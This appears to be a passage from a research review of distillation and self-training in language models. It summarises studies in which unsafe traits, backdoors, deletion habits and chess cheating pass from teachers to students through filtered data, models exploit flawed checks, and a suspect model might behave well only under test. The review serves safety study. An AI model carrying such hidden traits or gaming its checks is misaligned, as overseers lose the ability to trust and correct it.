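Tang and colleagues also tested the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. They used the Pythia family because some of its models started pretraining from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order, while others started from different weights. The researchers trained thousands of students on number lists under many settings and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. By chance, this should happen in fewer than 5 percent of runs.

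| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control (percent) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

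Only the first row is a pair with the same base model. Transfer also occurs in the other rows, but it is many times weaker, and the gains would look even smaller if they included failed runs. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer of animal preferences between different base models. The claim that transfer occurs only with a shared base model was too strong, but it remains a good rule of thumb for number lists.

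Ordinary text differs because it can carry more meaning. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for the United Kingdom answered everyday requests. Student models from other families acquired the preference even though a judge model had removed suspicious answers. Later researchers found faint hints of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and models could often spot. A student from any family can learn from such hints, so transfer across families is to be expected wherever the filter misses them. The same reasoning applies to agents' plans and scientific explanations, which are also ordinary text.

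### Agents that learn to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) examines whether a dangerous habit can pass through records of safe work. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right action, such as dealing with a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results in a log. The researchers removed every plan that used a deletion tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "purge", "clean" and "drop". They trained a student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the rest.

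The test had 100 tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, that allowed either a destructive action or a harmless one. The student chose a destructive action first on 35.5 percent of them, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model.

Part of that increase had nothing to do with the teacher's habit. The teacher's plans were about ten words long and named one tool, while the original model wrote about 65 words and several steps. A student trained on short plans learns to commit itself immediately, and sometimes the action it commits to is a deletion. To measure this, Dang and colleagues made a second teacher from the same 150 tasks in the same format, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They also tried a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. In a further test, the agents could look at files and policies before acting, and their actions took effect:

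| Student's teacher | Destruction first, one-step plan (percent) | Destruction first, several turns (percent) | Episodes that ended in destruction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Same tasks, reversible tools | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Deletion-prone | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

When the agents could investigate first, the control students acted almost like the untrained model, but the deletion-prone teacher's student did not. The 20-point gap in the middle column is the best estimate of how much the habit itself contributed.

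The estimate is rough, since three training runs of the main experiment gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. The results may have varied so much because the filtered training sets were small, averaging 145 plans and about 1,600 words. A judge model rechecked the filtered plans and removed one of 1,200, and the student retrained without that plan went from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. Removing one plan is unlikely to have made the student more destructive, so the change is probably noise.

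The filter itself may have leaked information. It removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so that teacher's students saw a different selection of tasks from the controls' students. In principle, the missing tasks could have revealed the habit even if every remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because with teachers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and students still became more destructive.

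Dang and colleagues also report transfer to another model family. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first on 25.5 percent of tasks, up from 16.2 percent before training. This is weak evidence, because one of the three runs fell below the untrained rate and the control students were all Llama models. The random-task teacher alone raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points, so the 9-point rise in Qwen could come entirely from the short format.

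The teacher was also extreme, because the researchers aimed for deletion in at least 80 percent of relevant tasks. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed, failing on 0 to 3 percent of trials in most conditions.

### Correct answers that shift safety choices

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used a setup closer to ordinary practice, with milder teachers, correct answers to science questions and students from other base models. They made two teachers by training Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, keeping a system online means delaying a safety patch. The *harm-avoiding* teacher learned to take the system offline, and the *harm-accepting* teacher learned to leave it running.

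The researchers tested the models on ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal only by accepting a risk of harm to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6 percent of the scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 percent and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9 percent. The teachers' scores on knowledge tests and their willingness to answer harmful requests did not change significantly.

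Each teacher then answered thousands of questions in science and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once, so all the training sets covered the same questions and contained only correct answers. The table shows how often students trained on these answers avoided harm, in percent:

| Student | Untrained | Harm-accepting teacher | Original Qwen3-32B as teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two altered teachers (points) |
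|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

The teachers themselves differed by 31 points, so a large part of the gap carried over to students that share no base model with them. Two further training runs with the Qwen2.5 and Granite students gave gaps of 17 to 23 points. All the students improved or held steady on held-out science questions, whichever teacher they had, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen no reason to prefer one teacher's answers over the other's.

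After training with the harm-accepting teacher, two of the three students avoided harm more often than before. The third avoided it less often, but the drop was not significant. The students still missed most of the improvement that the original Qwen3-32B would have given them. Their willingness to answer harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so the transfer was fairly specific to this kind of trade-off.

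The effect also depends on the teacher in ways nobody has explained. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose harm avoidance differed by 27 points. The corresponding gap between students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and close to 0 for Granite. Ministral inherited less than Qwen2.5 did, even though it comes from the same company as the teacher.

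### Masking, rewriting and later training

Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens accounted for the difference by masking them out of the loss. They masked a token if, given the same preceding text, the teacher that wrote the answer would write that token and the other teacher would write a different one. About 2 percent of tokens met this condition. Masking them reduced the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Masking the same number of other tokens at random left the gap about the same. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed.

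The masked tokens were often plain words such as "how" and "rather", and the same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another, so a list of forbidden words wouldn't work. The method also needs a second teacher that differs from the first mainly in the trait. A developer who suspects that its own model picked up a trait during RL might use an earlier version as the second teacher, but one who buys or collects another company's outputs usually has no suitable model to compare them with.

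Rewriting the answers seems like a more practical defence, since it replaces the teacher's wording. Tang and Yen had each of the untrained student models paraphrase the answers. For the Granite student, the gap was 22 points after Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 15 after Ministral did and 7 after Granite itself did. The gap never disappeared for any student.

The model that rewrites the answers also acts as a second teacher. Ministral is the least harm-avoiding of the three models. When it rewrote the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, the Qwen2.5 student ended up 10 points below its untrained level of harm avoidance, compared with 23 points above when it was trained on the original answers.

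After distillation, Tang and Yen gave the students preference training on safety, in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to each request and learns to favour the better one. This raised harm avoidance more than it narrowed the gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original Qwen3-32B. Harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students rose from 31.0 to 39.3 percent for Qwen2.5 and from 28.1 to 65.5 percent for Granite. The original teacher's students reached 52.1 and 72.5 percent with the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data cut harm avoidance to 8 percent or less in every student and made them much more willing to answer harmful requests.

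### Traits in the teacher's scores

In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's own answers, so there is no teacher-written text to mask or rewrite. Tang and Yen's teachers still passed on their attitudes this way, though less strongly. After training on knowledge questions, the gap was 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found much larger effects when the teacher and student shared a base model and the teacher was badly misaligned. They created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give one kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice, until 83 percent of its test answers were misaligned. A fresh copy of Llama trained on the teacher's filtered answers to ordinary requests gave misaligned answers 58 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. Another copy trained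 on its own answers, which the teacher only scored, and reached 67 percent. In a related test with Qwen3-14B, the researchers deleted the student's misaligned answers before they could affect training, but the final rate of misalignment did not change.

These students trained with reverse KL, which in Li and colleagues' experiments stopped a teacher's list-shortening error from reaching the student. The results are compatible because that error depended on a single decision the student almost never made, while a general attitude probably shifts the teacher's scores slightly on many tokens that the student writes often.

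The student's training tasks also affect how much misalignment it inherits. When Askin and colleagues used competition mathematics instead of ordinary requests, the misalignment rate fell to about 25 percent for both methods, even with six times as many examples. The teacher still determined which kinds of request brought out the bad behaviour. A narrow, technical training set therefore gives some protection, much more than a broad set of open-ended requests.

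### Skills and backdoors

A sentence in a prompt can produce simple traits such as a favourite animal or a general tendency to do harm. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that a prompt can't easily produce. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer everyday requests unrelated to spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 44 percent, while a control student stayed at 27. When the researchers trained only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 60 percent. A student from another model family, Nemotron 3 Nano, didn't improve, although it learned the task easily when trained on it directly.

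Another experiment involved a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of such prompts and never on the others. In a third experiment, a steered teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

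The chess students and the main backdoor students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A developer who has only text can't do this. With text alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the student gave its first French answer to a woman's name only after about 3.4 million lists.

In some experiments, backdoors failed to pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) describes teachers trained to refuse any request that contained certain words. Students trained on the teachers' text almost never refused, whether the text was number lists or answers to ordinary requests. When students learned from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary requests instead, one refused 85.5 percent of requests that contained the trigger. Dang and colleagues also found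 that a deletion habit tied to a trigger phrase did not pass through filtered plans, although their teacher had learned it only weakly. A backdoor changes little in the teacher's output when the trigger is absent, so a modest amount of sampled text contains very little evidence of it. These results are more reassuring for developers who distil from text than for those who merge specialists using full probabilities.

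Knowledge of a test can transfer in a similar way. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions of a science exam, ARC-Challenge, and then trained a small Qwen3 student on the teacher's number lists. The student scored 56 percent on the exam, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 47 percent. On a harder exam, GPQA, the difference was only 1.5 points, too small to mean much. If the ARC result holds up, a developer could remove every exam question from its training data and still get an inflated score.

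### Distillation as a way to lose bad traits

Some safety researchers hope to use distillation to transfer a model's skills without its dangerous behaviour. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a developer with a capable model that may have become dangerous during RL, for instance because it learned to cheat on its tasks. The developer has the model produce many trajectories that show its skills, removes any that look bad, and trains a weaker, trusted model on the rest. The developer can choose which tasks the suspect model performs and which attempts to keep, whereas during the original RL it had to use whatever tasks built the skills, even if they also taught the model to cheat.

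Filtering worked in *Countdown-Code*, where students trained without the hacked solutions did not learn to hack. Students also usually have less of a trait than their teachers, so even imperfect filtering may remove some of it.

Redwood Research calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and lists several ways they could fail. Some bad trajectories may be too subtle to detect. The training method may tend to produce the same flaw in any capable model. The trajectories may also contain so much information about the suspect model that the student develops a similar internal structure, even if every trajectory is harmless. Subliminal learning is a small-scale example of this last failure.

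The cheapest version of the plan distils the skills back into the suspect model's own base model, but hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. A student with a different base model should inherit less from hidden patterns, but it may also learn the skills less well, and Tang and Yen's student models inherited a safety attitude anyway. Nobody has yet compared the two options for the same suspect model and the same skills. The comparison would need a good test for the trait, which is hard to design if the suspect model behaves well whenever it might be under test.

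## Experiments on training a model on its own traces

A developer can avoid another model's errors and hidden traits by training a model on its own traces. These traces suit the model very well, but they contain little that it could not already write. New information has to come from elsewhere, usually from a check on the results or a hint that the model sees only during training.

### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) first set out the loop for language models. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in its prompt and had it write short reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and had the new model attempt the questions again. They started each round of training from the original weights to limit overfitting.

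The model learns nothing in this loop from questions it always gets wrong, so progress eventually stops. To fix this, the researchers had the model reason backwards from the known answer. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, they marked "grocery cart" as correct, and the model only had to explain why. They then deleted the mark from the training row, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

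| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (percent) | GSM8K (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without backward reasoning | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with backward reasoning | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, the full method nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger that had trained on the answers alone. Backward reasoning helped little on the GSM8K word problems, where it added only 0.5 percent of the training questions. In Mendes and colleagues' experiment, training on competition solutions written to fit a known answer made the student worse. Perhaps the results differ because a common-sense answer nearly determines its one-line justification, while the numerical answer to a competition problem gives little clue to the method.

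Bad reasoning also passed the check, because a guess among five options is right one time in five. Some of GPT-J's explanations merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied attempts instead of reasoning backwards from the correct answer, but this produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

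### What the check adds

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and a developer trains it on 1,000 attempts without checking them. Half of those attempts are correct, so the model will still be right about half the time. If a perfect check first removes the 500 wrong attempts, training makes correct answers more likely. The model wrote the text in both cases, so the new information comes from the 1,000 pass-or-fail results.

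Suppose the check accepts every correct attempt but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. The damage depends on how hard the problem is:

| Correct attempts out of 1,000 | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2 percent |
| 20 | about 20 | about half |
| 0 | 20 | all |

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked accepted answers and found more errors on problems where the model had needed more attempts to get an answer accepted. Judge models underestimated this effect. A developer who keeps sampling until an answer passes will therefore collect the worst data on the hardest problems.

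In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), wrongly rejecting correct attempts does much less harm than wrongly accepting incorrect ones, provided enough correct attempts remain. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested both kinds of error in self-training on code, with 944 training rows in every condition and eight training runs of each. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs changed the success rate on new problems by 0.03 points, well within the noise. Wrongly accepted programs at a dose of one quarter lowered it by 1.58 points, so a strict check is better than a lenient one for this kind of self-training.

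In RL, training makes a wrongly rejected attempt less likely, rather than just leaving it out. Even so, RL tolerates many random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model keeps improving as long as the check accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones, and its programming experiments support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best average test score was 0.892 when the check made each kind of error 5 percent of the time. It was still 0.878 when the check accepted half of all wrong attempts, and 0.896 when it instead rejected half of all correct ones. The score fell to 0.781 only when both rates were 50 percent, which makes the check no better than chance. Most of these scores come from one training run each.

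Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a check that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. More generally, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the loop removes only the errors its check can detect.

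### Learning from a hint the student cannot see

A hint can supply information that a pass-or-fail result can't, such as which file contains a fault. In self-distillation with privileged information, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the hint. The student writes an attempt, and each token $y_t$ gets the score

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

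where $x$ is the task and $c$ is the hint. In the `mean` example, suppose the student starts to edit the tests, a step with a probability of 0.3 without the hint and 0.03 with it. The score is ln(0.03/0.3) = −2.30, so training makes that step less likely. Raising the average score amounts to reducing the reverse KL between student and teacher.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an expert demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's prompt as a hint and asked the model for its own response. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42 percent of the time without a demonstration and 100 percent with the matching one. The 100 percent is not surprising, because the demonstration contained the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them.

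They then trained the model to respond in this way without the demonstrations. In one experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The self-distilled model answered 89 percent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after SFT. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 percent.

Self-distillation also helped when the demonstrations lacked detailed reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2 percent on medical questions. SFT on these demonstrations lowered its score to 23.5 percent and shortened its responses by about 30 percent. Self-distillation on the same data raised the score to 43.7 percent and kept most of the response length.

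Self-distillation requires a model good enough to make use of the demonstration. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by four and seven points respectively. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as SFT. Some students began their answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, a phrase they had picked up from the teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

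Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT damaged the model's other abilities, while self-distillation mostly preserved them. They attribute the difference to training on text the student wrote. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered far more than who wrote the text, which is a reason to doubt that explanation, although their experiments used larger models as teachers.

### Hints from another model's actions

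Many closed models expose their actions but not their reasoning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested whether the actions alone make useful hints. They turned the shortest successful DeepSeek-V3.1 trajectory for each task into a hint, which was either a list of tool calls, with or without their arguments, or a summary written by the student model.

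Their method, π-Distill, uses RL to train the model to succeed with the hint, while keeping its attempts close to what it would write without one:

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the same time, the model learns to produce the successful attempts without the hint. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on planning trips and on customer service for a shop, averaged over three runs:

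| Training | Trip planning (percent) | Customer service (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| RL | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's actions, then RL | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's reasoning and actions, then RL | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| RL with self-distillation on the student's attempts | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, both objectives weighted equally | 41.1 | 30.6 |

Hints based on actions alone did at least as well as training on DeepSeek's full reasoning. The lead in customer service is within the variation between runs, and the trip-planning score had a large standard deviation of seven points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same version of π-Distill led on trip planning but not on customer service.

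The model was trained to imitate only its own attempts, but hints from DeepSeek-V3.1 had influenced them. The term "self-distillation" therefore does not fully describe the data's provenance unless the developer also records who wrote the hints.

Hints did not always help. On trip planning, certain hints at first lowered Qwen3-8B's score and helped only after training had taught the model to use them. In other runs, the model learned to ignore its hints and ended up worse than with plain RL. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of hint and found that a correct solution alone was not enough. Detailed trajectories, observations from the environment and advice about the student's mistakes often worked better. The improvement in the teacher's score from a hint did not reliably predict how much the student would learn.

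### When a model's own traces help or hurt

Without hints, the evidence for a model's own traces is mixed. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train a reasoning model to write less on easy problems. They had it solve 1,000 problems, then gave a non-reasoning model from the same family more and more of each solution until it could reach the answer. They cut each solution at that point and trained the reasoning model on the shortened solutions. Trained on its own solutions, the model scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 53.3 percent on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it scored 43.3 and 26.7 percent.

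Each test has only 30 problems, so the AIME difference amounts to two problems. The untrained model scored 73.3 percent on AIME, so training on either set of solutions made it worse there. In the paper's main results, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own solutions lowered its HMMT score from 39.4 to 32.7 percent, so the 53.3 percent was probably luck. The experiment suggests that when the aim is shorter reasoning, training a model on its own traces does less damage than training it on another model's, but it doesn't show that a model's own traces make it reason better.

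Fan and colleagues also found that training on only the 421 solutions with correct answers gave worse scores than training on all 1,000. The filter removed more than half the data and most of the long attempts at hard problems, so this result doesn't show that checking answers is harmful.

Training on its own traces failed more clearly with a coding agent. Lauffer and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter agent already trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories and had it attempt a set of repair tasks three times. It solved 36 percent. After they trained it further on its own successes, its performance on new issues fell severely. The same procedure made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter agent, but the smaller agent's training data also included 1,000 of Claude's trajectories, which may have protected it.

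An agent can read the same file repeatedly and still fix an easy bug, so even though every trajectory had passed its tests, Lauffer and colleagues removed any with three identical consecutive actions or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. In a related experiment, where a stronger model took over partway through the 7-billion-parameter agent's attempts, this filter removed about 8 percent of the data. The agent solved 13.3 percent of test issues before training, 17 percent after training on the filtered data, and 11 percent after training on the unfiltered data.

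The 32-billion-parameter agent still did poorly with the filter, so repetition doesn't fully explain the problem. Its successful traces may have contained subtler bad habits that further training on Claude's work would have corrected.

### Fresh tasks and room to improve

Even with a good check, a model tends to learn less from each repeated round on the same tasks. If it solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten, ten attempts at each give nine training rows for the easy problem and one for the hard one. In *Better, Faster* (2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on medical questions rose and then fell over five rounds of STaR, possibly because it overfitted to easy questions. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) found that self-training on word problems worked reliably only when the problems were moderately difficult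 for the model. Accuracy tended to decline on very easy sets and became unstable on very hard ones.

A model can write its own training tasks, but they may become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between the third and fifth rounds of training on its own problems. When the researchers penalised problems that repeated earlier ones or tested the same skills, the score kept rising and reached 52.6.

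Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, combined self-written tasks with a very reliable source of answers. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted four times what each would print. If any prediction was wrong, the program joined the training set, with its real output supplied by the Lua interpreter. Because the interpreter supplies the answer, the model can learn even from programs it never predicts correctly, which STaR can do only by reasoning backwards from a known answer. Each of three rounds added new programs and retrained from the original weights on all the programs so far. Schröder then tested the models on 2,340 newly drawn programs:

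| Round | Programs in the training set | Correct predictions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 300 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 900 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 2,100 | 16.7 |

The first round's gain on the new exam was indistinguishable from zero. On an earlier exam, it had raised the number of correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131 out of 889, but that exam contained only programs the original model had failed, so some improvement was likely by chance.

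It is also uncertain whether repeating the loop helps. A model trained once on 2,100 programs that the original model had written and selected scored 14.6 percent. The three-round method scored 2.1 points higher, but the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6, which includes zero. The gains applied only to answers given without written reasoning. The original model got at least 47.3 percent right when it could reason first.

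In a smaller, exploratory experiment, it made no detectable difference which model wrote the training tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 10.9 correct answers out of 46 when it wrote its own tasks, and 11.2 when a 27-billion-parameter model wrote them. The interpreter supplied the answers in both cases, so a stronger model could add little by writing the tasks.

Schröder also trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on its own attempts at software, firmware and mechanical-design tasks. For tasks where every attempt had failed, one version of the training used the failed checks and any available reference solution as hints. Two rounds of training produced no measurable gain when all the models were tested under the same conditions. The first round had seemed to help in an earlier comparison, but server failures had cut short part of the original model's test.

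The agent had reliable checks, but the original model already solved about nine in ten of the exam tasks. Most of the single-fault repair tasks used for training were too easy. The agent solved them on every attempt, and RL gets no signal from identical results. The small Lua model had far more room to improve and a steady supply of programs it got wrong. Together with the coding agent whose performance declined, these cases suggest self-training needs a reliable check, fresh tasks of suitable difficulty, and a filter for bad habits the check misses. No experiment varied all of these separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

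### One attempt and many attempts

A higher score on single attempts can hide a loss of variety. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 30 percent of its attempts. Its single-attempt score is 30 percent, and its chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97 percent. Suppose that after self-training it solves five of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other five never. Its single-attempt score has risen to 45 percent, but its ten-attempt score has fallen from 97 to 50 percent. Further RL will get no successful attempts to reinforce on the five problems the model no longer solves.

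This risk is greatest when the model also checks its own answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) studied training that treated a model's most common answer as correct. Repeated selection narrowed the range of answers and made other correct solutions harder to recover. Rewarding unusual reasoning helped preserve them. The risk remains even when the check is correct. In Mendes and colleagues' work, RL on over 40,000 problems raised the student's single-attempt scores but lowered its scores over 128 attempts.

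Outside demonstrations seem to help. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation beat both SFT and the original model. The margin was similar at every number of attempts up to 128, so the training had done more than make the model's already likely solutions more likely.

The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL improved success over many attempts more than reverse KL did. Shenfeld and colleagues also got their best results with forward KL, although their theory pointed to reverse KL. But forward KL passed on most of the teacher's errors in the *ErrOPD* experiments, and it may also have helped pass phrases such as "Based on the text..." to Shenfeld and colleagues' student models.

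## Identifying which model wrote a student's training data

When a developer doesn't keep or publish provenance records, researchers can try to infer the teacher model from the student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested ways to do this on GPT-2 students, each trained on the outputs of one of five larger models. Picking the teacher whose wording was most similar to the student's did little better than guessing, and picking the one that gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

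Grammatical patterns identified the teacher better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "let me start" became verb, pronoun, verb, and trained a classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns. Depending on the task, it picked the right teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Students pick up their teachers' sentence habits, but an error rate of at least 29 percent is too high to settle a dispute.

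### Comparing the student with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of the student as a reference. Each candidate teacher answers a set of prompts, and the auditor computes the average loss per token on those answers under the earlier version, $\ell_R$, and under the student, $\ell_S$. The candidate with the largest $\ell_R - \ell_S$ is the most likely teacher.

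Suppose the loss on candidate A's answers is 0.55 under the earlier version and 0.50 under the student, while the loss on candidate B's answers is 1.20 and 0.80. B is more likely to have written the training data, because training reduced the loss on B's answers by 0.40 and on A's by only 0.05. The student assigns higher probabilities to A's answers than to B's, but A's were already easier to predict before training.

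This method identified the correct teacher for all 19 test students when choosing among four candidates. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven released models with documented R1 training data. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed on all seven. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the method works least well for the teachers outsiders are most likely to ask about.

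### Attribution from grammatical patterns

A method from September 2026, SCOUT, needs only text. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe these steps:

1. The auditor chooses a pool of candidate teachers and gives the same 200 probe prompts to the student and every candidate. SCOUT uses the first 2,000 characters of each response.
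2. Software replaces the words and symbols with grammatical tags and counts every run of three, four or five tags. Each candidate's average counts form its profile.
3. SCOUT drops the 15 percent of patterns whose frequency varies least among the candidates, since these do little to tell them apart.
4. For each prompt, it measures the distance between the student's counts and each candidate's profile.
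5. It adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates usually come to the same profile.

The adjusted score for candidate $T_k$ is

$$Z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)}{\sigma(T_k)}.$$

Here $\delta_i(S,T_k)$ is the student's distance from the profile on prompt $i$, $\mu_i(T_k)$ is the other candidates' average distance from it on that prompt, and $\sigma(T_k)$ is the spread of their distances. SCOUT selects the candidate with the lowest score, or none if the runner-up is too close.

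Suppose the student's average distance is 0.40 from A and 0.45 from B, while the other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B. With a spread of 0.10 in both cases, A scores −0.2 and B scores −1.5. The other candidates are almost as close to A as the student is, so the student's resemblance to B is stronger evidence of which model wrote its training data.

Some of the patterns are formatting, such as Llama-3.3-70B's "Step 1" headings, and a student could copy a template without picking up anything else. Jang and colleagues therefore stripped out the Markdown and mathematical markup. Nine of Qwen3-8B's ten most distinctive patterns, mostly variants of "let me", stayed the same. None of Llama's survived exactly, but its headings remained as ordinary words. Even in the stripped text, all 19 students trained on mathematics had moved more towards their own teacher's profile than towards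 the other teachers'. Teachers' habits also remained visible in the students after the researchers removed the labels that some models put around their reasoning.

The main test used 19 students trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation. A method had to name the right teacher on two separate sets of prompts. The researchers then took the true teacher out of the pool and counted how often each method wrongly settled on another model:

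| Method | Mathematics: correct | Conversation: correct | Mathematics: false matches | Conversation: false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rawat and colleagues | 11 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A language model as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

Whether SCOUT avoids false matches depends on the filter in step 3. When the filter dropped 25 percent of the patterns instead of 15, SCOUT made false matches for 13 of the 19 mathematics students. Dropping 10 percent worked about as well as 15, but an auditor with an unfamiliar pool cannot easily tell which setting is safe.

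Jang and colleagues also tested SCOUT on twelve released models that other groups had built, mostly through RL, from two of DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen students. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models on all four prompt sets, and never picked it for the two original Qwen models. This test was easier than the first because R1 was always a candidate and SCOUT had to choose one. Still, it shows that a teacher's style can survive a lot of RL, as it also did in thirteen public training sequences with five different teachers. RL rewards correct answers, and opening a sentence with "let me" probably makes little difference to correctness.

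### Later teachers, relatives and missing candidates

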